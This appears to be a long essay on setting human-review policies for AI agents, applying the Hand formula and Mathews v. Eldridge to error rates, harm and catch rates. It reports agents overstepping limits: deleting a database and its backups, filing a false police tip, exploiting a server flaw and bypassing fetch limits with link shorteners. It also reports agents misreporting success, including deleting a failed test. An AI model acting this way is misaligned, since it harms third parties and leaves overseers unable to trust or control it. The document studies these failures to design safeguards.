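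People don't seem to weigh the formula's parts equally when they judge carelessness without it. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger (2025) found in experiments that the probability of harm disproportionately influenced ordinary people's judgments of what was reasonable, perhaps without their realizing it. If managers think similarly when they set review policies by instinct, they will probably devote too much review to preventing likely small mistakes and too little to preventing rare disasters like the database deletion.

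Lawyers have begun to apply Hand's formula to the people who oversee AI. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the burden B is badly defined for these overseers. Suppose a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns that doctors cannot see. A doctor cannot verify the result, so Htin says that B effectively approaches infinity. The formula then breaks down, or it excuses everyone because the precaution is too burdensome.

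The difficulty is easier to handle if the cost of the review is kept separate from its catch rate, d. Having a doctor look at the scan for two minutes costs the usual amount, but d is close to zero, so p × d × H is also close to zero, however serious a missed tumour would be. The hospital therefore has a reason to skip this review, but it still needs to take other precautions. Testing the system on past patients whose diagnoses are known, or doing a biopsy before surgery, may catch many of the errors that the doctor can't see.

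Htin proposes replacing the vague burden with specific duties. Companies that use AI would have to design the reviewer's task around human abilities, for example by showing when the system is working outside the range of its training data, and train reviewers on the system's failures. Developers would have to show that they followed a recognized safety standard, and both would report failures so that courts and insurers could estimate P. Several of these duties would raise the catch rate, which is a better aim than merely requiring that a person be present. But Htin goes too far in claiming that if a company skips cheap design steps and serious harm follows, its negligence is mathematically evident. Negligence also depends on how much those steps would have reduced the chance of harm. A $10 training video that doesn't help reviewers catch more errors isn't worth buying, even if the next error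 costs $200,000.

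## Estimating the chance that an action is wrong

The review rule requires a value for p, the chance that a proposed action is wrong. A company that keeps logs has many figures that resemble p, such as how often people reject an agent's proposals or how often customers complain. The parties in *Mathews v. Eldridge* also had such figures, and the highest was almost 18 times the lowest.

### Reversals and rejections

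Organizations supporting Eldridge argued that the disability procedure must be inaccurate because appeals so often reversed its decisions. A reversal could come at reconsideration or later. The opinion reprinted by the Social Security Administration gives three reversal rates, each based on a different set of cases.

| Reversal rate | Cases counted |
|---|---|
| 58.6% | Reconsideration decisions that people appealed further |
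| 12.2% | All decisions to deny benefits, with reversals at any stage |
| 3.3% | All decisions to deny benefits, leaving out reversals at reconsideration |

Reconsideration was left out because it took a median of only two months, so people went without their money for less time. The shorter wait reduced the harm, but a decision that the agency corrected after two months was still wrong, so 12.2% is the closest of the three to an error rate.

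Even 12.2% could be too high or too low. People could submit new evidence at every stage, and doctors did new examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases, so a reversal might only mean that the evidence had changed. On the other hand, the figure leaves out people who accepted a wrong decision without appealing, as well as people who had recovered but kept receiving benefits, since they had nothing to appeal. The Court called the reversal rates relevant but "certainly not controlling".

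The share of an agent's actions that people reject has the same defects. A user may reject a correct action after a change of mind, and a busy user may accept a wrong one. In the previous section's example, 3% of refunds are wrong. If reviewers reject 60% of the wrong refunds and 5% of the correct ones, they reject about 6.7% of all refunds, more than twice the true error rate. Only about a quarter of the refunds they reject are wrong.

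A company that knows its reviewers' catch rate (d) and their rate of false blocks (f) can work backwards from the share they reject, R:

p = (R − f) / (d − f)

With the figures above, this gives 3% again, but the answer is very sensitive to f. If the company believes that reviewers wrongly stop 6% of good refunds when they really stop 5%, its estimate of p falls from 3% to 1.2%, which is low enough to make it drop a worthwhile review. Complaints are no better a guide, because a customer who gets $400 by mistake is unlikely to complain.

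### Auditing a sample

A more direct way to estimate p is to draw actions at random from the log, including those nobody questioned, and have someone who knows the work judge each one. If six refunds out of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 6.4%. Review of refunds was worthwhile above 1.45%, which falls inside that interval, so this audit is too small to show whether review is worthwhile. If 12 refunds out of 400 are wrong, the estimate is the same, but the interval is about 1.6% to 5.2%. All of it is above 1.45%, which supports reviewing refunds.

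Rare errors need much larger samples. Suppose an auditor checks n deletions and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so n × p is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n. Showing that deletions go wrong less than 0.2% of the time takes about 1,500 sampled deletions with no errors. If one of the sampled deletions is wrong, the required sample rises to about 2,400. Good agents often fail the error-free test, since an agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 deletions without a mistake.

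The number of cases a company needs to audit depends on how high the chance of error must be for review to be worthwhile. A two-minute review of a database query is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of queries are wrong, and three audited queries without an error are enough to rule that out. Review of the deletion is worthwhile if the chance of error is above one in 60,000, and ruling that out would take about 180,000 audited deletions without an error. No company will audit that many, so a clean record can't justify skipping the $2 review when a wrong deletion could lose $200,000.

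The 3/n bound also assumes that the auditor notices every error and that the cases are independent and typical of future ones. A record of 1,500 deletions without an error is weak evidence about the risk of deleting customer databases if nearly all of those deletions were of temporary test data.

A simple random sample is wasteful when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a company's agent takes 100,000 actions a month, of which 500 are deletions. A random sample of 1,000 actions would contain about five deletions. Even if reviewers found no errors in those five, the upper bound on the error rate for deletions would be 45%. The company can instead sample risky types of action more heavily.

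| Class | Actions a month | Actions audited | Found wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Refunds | 9,500 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Deletions | 500 | 300 | 0 | Below 1% |

The audit found 15 wrong actions out of 1,000 (1.5%), but refunds and deletions make up a far larger share of the sample than of the log. To estimate the agent's overall error rate, the company weights each class's error rate by its share of all actions: 90% × 1% + 9.5% × 3% + 0.5% × 0%, or about 1.2%.

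Reweighting makes the overall estimate depend heavily on the thinly sampled class. Each sampled query represents 300 real ones, so finding one more wrong query would add 300 errors to the monthly estimate, more than all the wrong refunds combined. Reweighting also can't estimate the error rate of a class that nobody sampled, so a company that audits only the actions its software flags as suspicious will learn nothing about the errors the software misses.

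### Cases with known answers

An auditor can be unsure whether a real action was right. A company can avoid this problem by testing the agent on invented cases with known answers, such as a refund request from a customer who isn't entitled to one. It can also include rare situations more often than they occur in real work. At 500 deletions a month, 1,500 real cases take three months to collect, but a company could run 1,500 test deletions on copies of its databases in much less time.

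The US tax authority, the IRS, has tested its phone help line in this way for decades. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), an article on AI in public benefits, describes the history. The IRS began answering taxpayers' questions by phone in 1974. Four years later, a congressional committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, how many callers got through, how long they waited and whether the answers were correct. In a small first audit, about 87% of answers were correct, compared with 79% for harder questions that staff passed to a specialist. By 1987, GAO was finding that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete.

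It is hard to tell how much worse the service had become, because GAO had been changing its questions and sampling in the meantime. The IRS generally agreed that the questions were reasonable but criticized the survey's design. GAO conceded that "no one knows what constitutes a representative set" of questions. The main weakness of invented cases is that, although they give an exact error rate for the test, the company still has to argue that the test resembles the work.

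The IRS responded in 1988 with its own programme of test calls, meant to be closer to what taxpayers really asked. GAO checked the programme the following year and found it reliable. By 2008 the reported error rate had fallen to 9%, although callers were waiting longer, and in 2023 the IRS reported that 90.4% of its answers on tax law were correct. The IRS and GAO had agreed on a way to measure errors despite their different interests, which the parties in *Mathews* had not done.

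A 1989 IRS test also produced weak evidence for automation. The software guided staff through the questions to ask a caller, and preliminary results showed a 21% improvement in accuracy. But GAO pointed out that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused further money until there was more testing.

A company can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors an audit missed. Suppose it adds 20 wrong refunds to the ones an auditor checks, and the auditor finds 15 of them along with 12 real errors among 400 refunds. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones, the auditor found about three quarters of the real ones too. There were then probably about 16 real errors, so p is closer to 4% than to the 3% the auditor found.

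### The agent's own confidence

Audits and tests give one value of p for a whole class of actions. An agent could in principle do better by estimating the chance of error for each action it proposes. These estimates need to be calibrated, meaning that they match actual error rates. For example, about 5% of the refunds given a 5% chance of error should be wrong. To measure calibration, researchers usually group predictions by stated confidence and compare average confidence with the actual success rate in each group. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. An error of 0.42 means confidence was off by 42 percentage points on average.

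A company can use an agent's confidence to choose which refunds to check only if the agent tends to be less confident about the ones it gets wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An agent that gives every refund a 3% chance of error is perfectly calibrated if 3% are wrong, but its estimates give the company no reason to check one refund over another. AUROC measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

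Language models compute a probability for each word they write, but these probabilities don't measure the chance that an action is wrong. If an agent misreads an order for $40 as $400, it may then write "$400" with near certainty, because that amount follows from the misreading. Calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough either. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result, the result is right only 82% of the time. But a company can't rely on that multiplication, because agents sometimes recover from a mistake and sometimes repeat it.

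*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, argues that calibration methods built for single answers don't account for errors that compound or for uncertainty from outside tools. Its method instead estimates confidence from features of the agent's whole run, and beat strong baselines on eight benchmarks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, objects to scoring individual steps in long tasks because there are often many valid routes to the goal, so whether a single step was "correct" may have no clear answer.

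Agents tend to be far too confident when they estimate their chance of success on a whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that required changing, on average, 107 lines across four files. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each finished patch, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

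| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Newer models have since replaced all three, so the success rates are out of date. But the gap between the stated and actual chances of error is large enough to reverse a decision about review. Suppose a wrong patch costs $100, and a review costs $30 and catches 60% of wrong patches. At GPT's stated 27% chance of error, a review would seem to prevent $16.20 in losses on average, which is less than it costs. At the actual 65%, it prevents $39 on average, so it is worth doing.

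A company can correct the level of such estimates by comparing past predictions with outcomes and fitting a curve from one to the other. When Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT, the calibration error fell to 0.01. But the correction doesn't change the order of the predictions, so AUROC stays the same. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates are only slightly more informative than the 65% error rate that an audit would have found.

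Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 a patch. For GPT, it lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally, so the cheaper correction did the same thing better. For Claude and Gemini, it seemed to lower confidence more in bad patches, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

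Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its confidence that the whole task would succeed. The model received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.67. In a simulated household, training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task.

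Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found the same limit in software that reads a coding agent's run and predicts whether the run will fail. These predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how hard the task was for other models reached 0.92. Once Assunção accounted for task difficulty and model ability, reading the run added nothing measurable. A company seldom knows how other models did on the same task, so it won't match 0.92. But the result suggests that sorting actions into classes by difficulty and auditing each class is a better use of effort than asking an agent how its work is going.

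A model's internal activity may predict errors better than its output does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success on database, command-line and Python tasks from the internal activity of three small open models, and consistently did better than methods that used only the output. This approach requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

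An agent's report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. A company that counts errors by whether the tests pass would have recorded this session as a success.

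### Disagreement between models

A company can also have several models judge the same action and send it to a person if they disagree. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund, disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong. The two models' error rates therefore add up to

share of cases where they disagree + 2 × share where both are wrong

If two models disagree on 6% of refunds, their error rates must average at least 3%. The average could be much higher, because both models could give the same wrong answer on many of the other 94%, and comparing their answers would not reveal those errors.

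Agreement between models is less reassuring when they tend to make the same mistakes. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of cases. If the second is wrong on half of the cases the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%, and copies of a single model can share even more of their errors. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models beforehand whether a task would succeed, all three gave the same answer for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared answers were right. When told to look for bugs in the finished patch, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Disagreement is useful for finding cases to check, but a company shouldn't assume p is low just because the models agree.

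### Differences between tasks and over time

An agent's overall error rate can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate from 1 August to 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code to run and serve models. If a company gave its agents equal numbers of both tasks, the average success rate would be 52%. Basing the review policy on that average would lead the company to check the monitoring too much and the code too little.

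These figures can't be used directly as values of p. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treated the 25% as a 75% failure rate, but the 25% counts only successes without human intervention, so it excludes an agent that asked a sensible question and then wrote good code. The success rate also doesn't show how many actions were harmful, since a failed task may contain none and a successful one several. To estimate p, a company has to look at the actions it might review, such as merging the finished code.

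Rates also change quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the improvement doesn't measure ability alone. The cause hardly matters for a review policy, because p depends on both the agent and its work. An estimate from March would have been badly wrong by October.

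A correction for one model's overconfidence can also be wrong for another. Subtracting 38 percentage points lowers GPT-5.2-Codex's average prediction to its actual success rate, but the same subtraction would leave Gemini 3 Pro's average prediction 17 points too high. A company that replaces its model needs to audit again before relying on the old figures.

Wisconsin skipped that kind of check. During the pandemic, the state's unemployment agency used a machine-learning tool on claims that were on hold because the agency couldn't immediately verify eligibility. The tool either lifted the hold, so that the person got paid, or left the claim for staff. An official later said that the tool had "made no mistakes", but state auditors found that the agency had tested it at the start and then stopped monitoring its accuracy. Ho and colleagues report that the projected weekly error rate ranged from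 5.5% to 26.8% over six months. The agency resisted ongoing tests, apparently because it thought they meant retraining the tool, which it considered necessary only after a major change such as a new law. Appeals could not have revealed the holds that the tool lifted by mistake, because the people who got paid had no reason to appeal.

### Whether due process requires measurement

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies have a constitutional duty to measure such errors. An agency that adopts an AI system without evaluating it doesn't know how often the system will wrongly deprive people of benefits, so neither the agency nor a court can do the balancing *Mathews* requires. On this view, the duty to evaluate was implicit in *Mathews*, but agencies neglected it because the Court never stated it. Evaluation would also improve decisions for everyone, whereas an appeal mostly helps the person who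 brings it.

This reading of the case is open to doubt. The Court had no reliable error rate in *Mathews* and reasoned instead from the kind of evidence that disability decisions depend on. It wrote that "bare statistics" rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness, and it gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair. A judge following *Mathews* today could accept a similar argument about an AI system without asking for an audit.

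The argument is stronger as a criticism of that approach. The Court could reason about doctors' reports because judges know roughly how doctors work and go wrong, but nobody has comparable experience with a new automated system. Michigan's unemployment agency used one that accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Lawsuits proved a poor substitute for measuring the error rate. The claim that the agency had cut off payments without proper notice and a hearing survived an early motion to dismiss, but the court refused to let the victims sue as a class because their circumstances differed too much. Four plaintiffs remained, and an appeals court then held that the agency's supervisors were immune. An audit of 100 randomly chosen accusations in the system's first weeks would have found about 93 that were false.

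## Estimating the harm a wrong action would do

The review rule multiplies the chance of error by H, the loss if a wrong action goes through. For the refund, H was the $400 that the shop would pay out. For the database deletion, it was $200,000, a round number not based on any evidence. A company has usually never lost the database it is assessing, but it can estimate most of the factors that would determine the size of the loss.

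### The parts of harm

Some of the loss comes at once, when money leaves an account or records disappear. More may build up each day until someone notices the mistake and puts it right. Both kinds grow with the number of people or systems that the action reaches. Fixing the mistake also costs money, and it may recover only part of the immediate loss. Together these give

H = N × (a × (1 − s) + b × T) + u

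*N* is the number of people or firms that the mistake harms. Each immediately loses an amount *a*, later recovers a share *s* of it, and loses a further *b* for every day the mistake stands. *T* is the number of days the company takes to notice and fix the mistake, and *u* is the cost of the fix.

Suppose the database holds the bookings of 100 client firms. Each firm's records are worth $1,000, and each firm loses $250 for every day without service. Without a backup, engineers need three days and $25,000 to build a working replacement, and they cannot recover the old records. With a backup from the night before, they need half a day and $2,500, and they recover 95% of the records.

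| Part of the harm | Refund | Deletion, no backup | Deletion, with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or firms harmed (N) | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Immediate loss to each (a) | $400 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Share that comes back (s) | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Further loss to each per day (b) | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| Days until fixed (T) | No effect | 3 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the fix (u) | $0 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Harm (H) | $400 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

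The backup reduces the harm to a tenth. By the earlier formula, this shortens the best review time for the deletion from 11.4 minutes to 6.4. Losses from errors that no reviewer would catch also fall to a tenth, whereas a longer review would not reduce them.

The harm from a wrong refund also falls if the shop asks for its money back. If half of the customers return it and each request costs $10 in staff time, H is $210. In the earlier audit example, H has to stay at $400 because the 30% catch rate already includes the money the shop recovered, and lowering H would count that recovery twice.

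The formula adds up everyone's losses, but the company that sets the review policy may bear few of them. When there is no backup, the client firms lose $175,000 and the company loses $25,000, unless the clients sue or leave. A company that counted only its own loss would put the expected loss at $50 a deletion instead of $400 and would stop reviewing after about seven minutes. In Posner's example, a company that expects to pay for only 80% of its accidents underspends on safety equipment for the same reason. In the refund case, by contrast, the customer gains the $400 that the shop loses, so someone who cared equally about both would put the harm lower than the shop does.

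### Reversing an action and making good a loss

*Mathews* let the government hold its hearing after stopping benefits, partly because the government could repay people later. A recipient who eventually won got "full retroactive relief", so the Court treated his only interest as receiving the money without interruption. In the formula, s was 100% and only b × T remained. But New York's welfare recipients in *Goldberg* could get back payment too, and it wasn't enough because they had nothing to live on while they waited.

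Reversing an action restores the records to their earlier state, while making up for a loss leaves people as well off as if the mistake had never happened. A company can often do one without the other. If an agent wrongly freezes a customer's account, an employee can unfreeze it with one click, but the customer may have missed a rent payment. If an agent sends a parcel to the wrong address and a stranger opens it, the shop can't undo the delivery, but it can send another parcel, and the customer loses only a few days. OpenAI's advice to rate tools partly by whether their effects are reversible is useful, but a company that exempts every reversible action from review will miss cases like the frozen account.

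The *Mathews* opinion, as the Social Security Administration reprints it, covers both sides of this distinction. Eldridge had gone to court without finishing the agency's appeals, but the justices agreed to hear him because he had at least a plausible claim that a wrongful cut-off would damage him in a way "not recompensable through retroactive payments". They still ruled against him later in the opinion, so they accepted that back payment might not make up for the whole loss but thought the rest was usually too small to require an earlier hearing.

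The daily loss b is not constant, and doubling T can more than double the harm. A family with the median income and the median savings in the Court's figures could have replaced its whole income from savings for about four months, but the wait was more than a year. During those four months the family might lose little by waiting, but afterwards it could fall behind on rent or go without medicine. The same is true of a booking system. Customers will call back after an hour's outage, but after three days many of them will have booked elsewhere.

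A fallback helps only if the same error doesn't remove it. The Court expected that families who fell below subsistence could turn to other public programmes. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that the main federal programme for poor disabled people used the same definition of disability, so anyone wrongly found fit for work would be ineligible for both. The Court replied that food stamps and state or local welfare were still available. The agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database. A company that assumes a 95% recovery should therefore check that its own agent cannot delete the backups too.

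A right to reverse an action may be worth little in practice. The law let the government reclaim benefits from people who turned out to be ineligible, unless they were not at fault and reclaiming the money would defeat the law's purpose or be unfair. The Court expected such recoveries to offset very little of the cost. A shop with a legal right to recover every wrong refund should likewise base its estimate of the harm on how many customers have actually paid the money back.

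### A false tip to the police

An agent's mistake that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 did little damage, but the company and the people affected disagreed about how serious it was. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running a test in which it made up tasks and performed them on randomly chosen webpages. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings, it filled in the form for one of the cases. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street where the killing took place. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site gave no description of the perpetrator.

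Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police site automatically marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model made it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

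Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data that a token or fee was meant to protect, and using link shorteners to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none.

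Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far "had minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September, in which its models broke into other organizations' systems. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They agreed that their own safeguards had limited the impact, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as coming from someone who knew about a homicide.

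These assessments are compatible, because Anthropic was describing the damage that occurred and the police were also describing what the model had done. Neither gives the H that a review policy needs, which is the average harm across everything that might follow from such a submission. Suppose the spam filter stops nine out of ten false tips, and each one that gets through takes up $500 of detectives' time. The most likely loss is zero, but the expected loss is $50. A tip that drew suspicion onto an innocent person would do much greater harm, and people disagree about whether such harm has a price at all. Anthropic had no part in running the filter, and a company that relies on somebody else's safeguard to lower its estimate of H needs evidence that the safeguard works.

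Even a tip that nobody acts on takes work to clean up, and u should include that work. The police had to search their records for the tip, and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives afterwards. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each government agency whose site was involved in its cases.

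The delay did little harm in this case, since the tip was among the spam. The delay is still the most useful figure in the story for estimating harm, because another mistake might go unnoticed for just as long. Suppose an agent changes a setting in a shop's software, and the shop then overpays by $40 on each of ten orders a day. If someone notices after one day, the shop has lost $400. After 72 days, the loss is $28,800.

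### Rare, very large losses

A company could also estimate H by averaging the losses from past mistakes. This works for refunds, because the losses all fall within a narrow range, but it can fail badly when a few mistakes cost far more than the rest.

Suppose an agent writes to customers, and 3% of its messages are wrong. Out of every 10,000 wrong messages, 9,999 cost the company $50 each in apologies and credit. The remaining one has the company's customer list attached and costs $5 million. The average harm is

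(9,999 × $50 + 1 × $5,000,000) / 10,000 = $550

The single leak accounts for 91% of this $550 average. If the company examines 300 wrong messages, there is a 97% chance that it will see no leak and estimate H at $50, which is 11 times too low. If the sample includes the leak, the estimate will be about $16,700, which is 30 times too high. A sample of this size never gives an estimate close to $550. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one leak, the company would have to find about 30,000 wrong messages, which means auditing a million messages in all.

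The error is large enough to reverse the decision about review. The usual two-minute review costs $2 per message and averts an average loss of 90 cents if H is $50, or $9.90 if H is $550. The company would stop checking messages because nothing serious had gone wrong in its sample.

The Court's remark in *Mathews* that procedural rules should follow "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" would lead to the same mistake here. It was reasonable advice about disability benefits because the exceptions the Court had in mind were cases that depended on somebody's honesty, and a wrong decision in one of those cost the recipient about as much as in any other case. Even if one case in 10,000 cost ten times as much as a typical $50 case, it would raise the average by less than five cents. The leaked customer list costs 100,000 times as much as a typical wrong message, so a policy based on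 typical messages leaves out most of the harm. Posner's formula avoids this mistake because it counts a rare disaster in full, provided somebody has thought to include it.

Searching for rare cases works better than sampling at random, but it can also miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the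 same four incidents and no others as severe.

With four incidents in 481 million transcripts, a random sample of 141,000 would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic found three by reviewing that many transcripts because it chose ones where such an incident was possible. It missed the fourth because it hadn't identified all the places where one could occur.

The incidents also had a common cause. The same outside partner had built all four tests, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Counting the four as independent accidents would misrepresent the risk, because one wrong setting could have caused many more before anyone noticed.

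### What incidents and insurance can add

A company can use other companies' losses to learn about errors too rare to appear in its own records. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security software company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Such a count helps identify what can go wrong, but it can't provide an average loss, and incidents that become public are probably worse than those that companies fix quietly.

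A company can often estimate what a loss reported by someone else would cost if it happened to them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. To estimate its own loss from such an error, a studio could start with the cost of redoing the work. If this took five editors four months, at $10,000 a month each, it would cost $200,000. The studio would then add what it would owe the broadcaster for missing the release date. If the raw footage were also gone, the studio would have to film the season again, which would cost far more than re-editing it.

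Insurance premiums may be a better guide, since an insurer with thousands of customers sees losses that any one customer might never have. Suppose an insurer charges $250,000 a year to cover leaks like the one above and expects to pay out 60% of that, or $150,000, in claims. If the company sends 300 wrong messages a year, the insurer's estimate of the loss is $500 per wrong message, the same as the leak's share of the average in the example.

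For now, though, it is often unclear what a premium covers. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are trying to work out whether an autonomous AI system counts as a cyber attacker under existing policies, and who is liable when its actions cause a loss. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) raises the question of coverage, using the PocketOS deletion as an example. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), a lawyer at Reed Smith discusses gaps in cover, including supplier outages and models that fail gradually. If a policy would not pay for an agent's mistakes, its price can't be used to estimate what they cost.

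Insurance also changes who bears the harm without reducing it. A company that pays only the first $10,000 of any loss has little reason of its own to review a deletion that could cost $200,000. The insurer would pay the rest, so it could make review or backups a condition of cover.

### Scenarios, upper bounds and caps

When a loss is too rare to measure, a company can estimate the probability of each step that leads to it. The customer list leaks only if a wrong message has the wrong file attached, the file contains customer data, and the recipient misuses it. Suppose 1 in 100 wrong messages has a wrong attachment, 1 in 20 of those attachments is a customer list, and 1 in 5 recipients would misuse one. Multiplying these gives the 1 in 10,000 from the example. The company can estimate the first number from its log and the second by counting how many of the files the agent can access hold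 customer data, so it has to guess only the third.

Each figure must be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the agent usually attaches a wrong file because it has exported too much data, far more than 1 in 20 wrong attachments will be customer lists, so multiplying by 1 in 20 will greatly underestimate the chance of a leak.

The estimate that one in 10,000 wrong messages causes the leak doesn't have to be very accurate. Review costs $2 per message and stops 60% of the 3% that are wrong, so it is worthwhile if H is above about $111. H is above that as long as the leak happens in more than one in 80,000 wrong messages, so the company should still review even if the estimate is almost eight times too high.

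An upper bound on harm is easier to find than an average. If the payment system rejects refunds above $500, no single refund can lose more than that. For a tool that looks up public prices, the worst result might be a $20 mistake in a quotation. With a 1% chance of error, even a perfect review would save at most 20 cents on average, so the company can let the tool run without estimating H more precisely. A high upper bound is much less useful, because treating every wrong message as a $5 million leak would make almost any amount of review seem worthwhile. The company's own worst case may also understate the total harm, because the company can lose only what it owns, and its customers would bear any damage beyond that.

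A company can also lower the upper bound on harm by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose its email software blocks any attachment with more than ten customers' records, which reduces the cost of the worst leak from $5 million to $5,000. The average harm falls from $550 to $50.50. A review now averts an average of 91 cents of harm and costs $2, so the company no longer needs to check every message. The drawback is that an employee has to send the larger files that customers legitimately need.

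A cap on each action doesn't limit the total loss from repeated actions. An agent that can refund no more than $500 at a time could still make 200 wrong refunds overnight and lose $100,000. A daily limit of $5,000 would prevent this. It would also make T, the time before someone notices the error, matter less, since the loss could grow by only $5,000 a day.

A written instruction does little to limit the harm an agent can do. The list of forbidden actions in Anthropic's test omitted the action that caused the trouble, and the agent at PocketOS broke a rule that did cover its action. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Limits in software are harder to get around, though Claude used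 the link shorteners to get past one. A list of the few things an agent may do is safer than a list of things it may not, because it also blocks actions the designers didn't foresee.

After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This also blocks harmless visits to websites, which makes it harder to test how the company's models use the web. The restriction makes most sense while the company can't say how large the next mistake might be or how soon anyone would notice it.

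## How many wrong actions a human reviewer catches

Human review of an agent's actions is valuable only for the errors it catches, which is the "probable value" of a safeguard in *Mathews*. Most of the examples so far are based on the assumption that a two-minute review catches 60% of wrong actions, but people who approve a coding agent's commands one after another may catch far fewer.

### A test with 1,053 people

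By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026 the company began replacing those requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier, a second AI model, decides whether a command may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two approaches.

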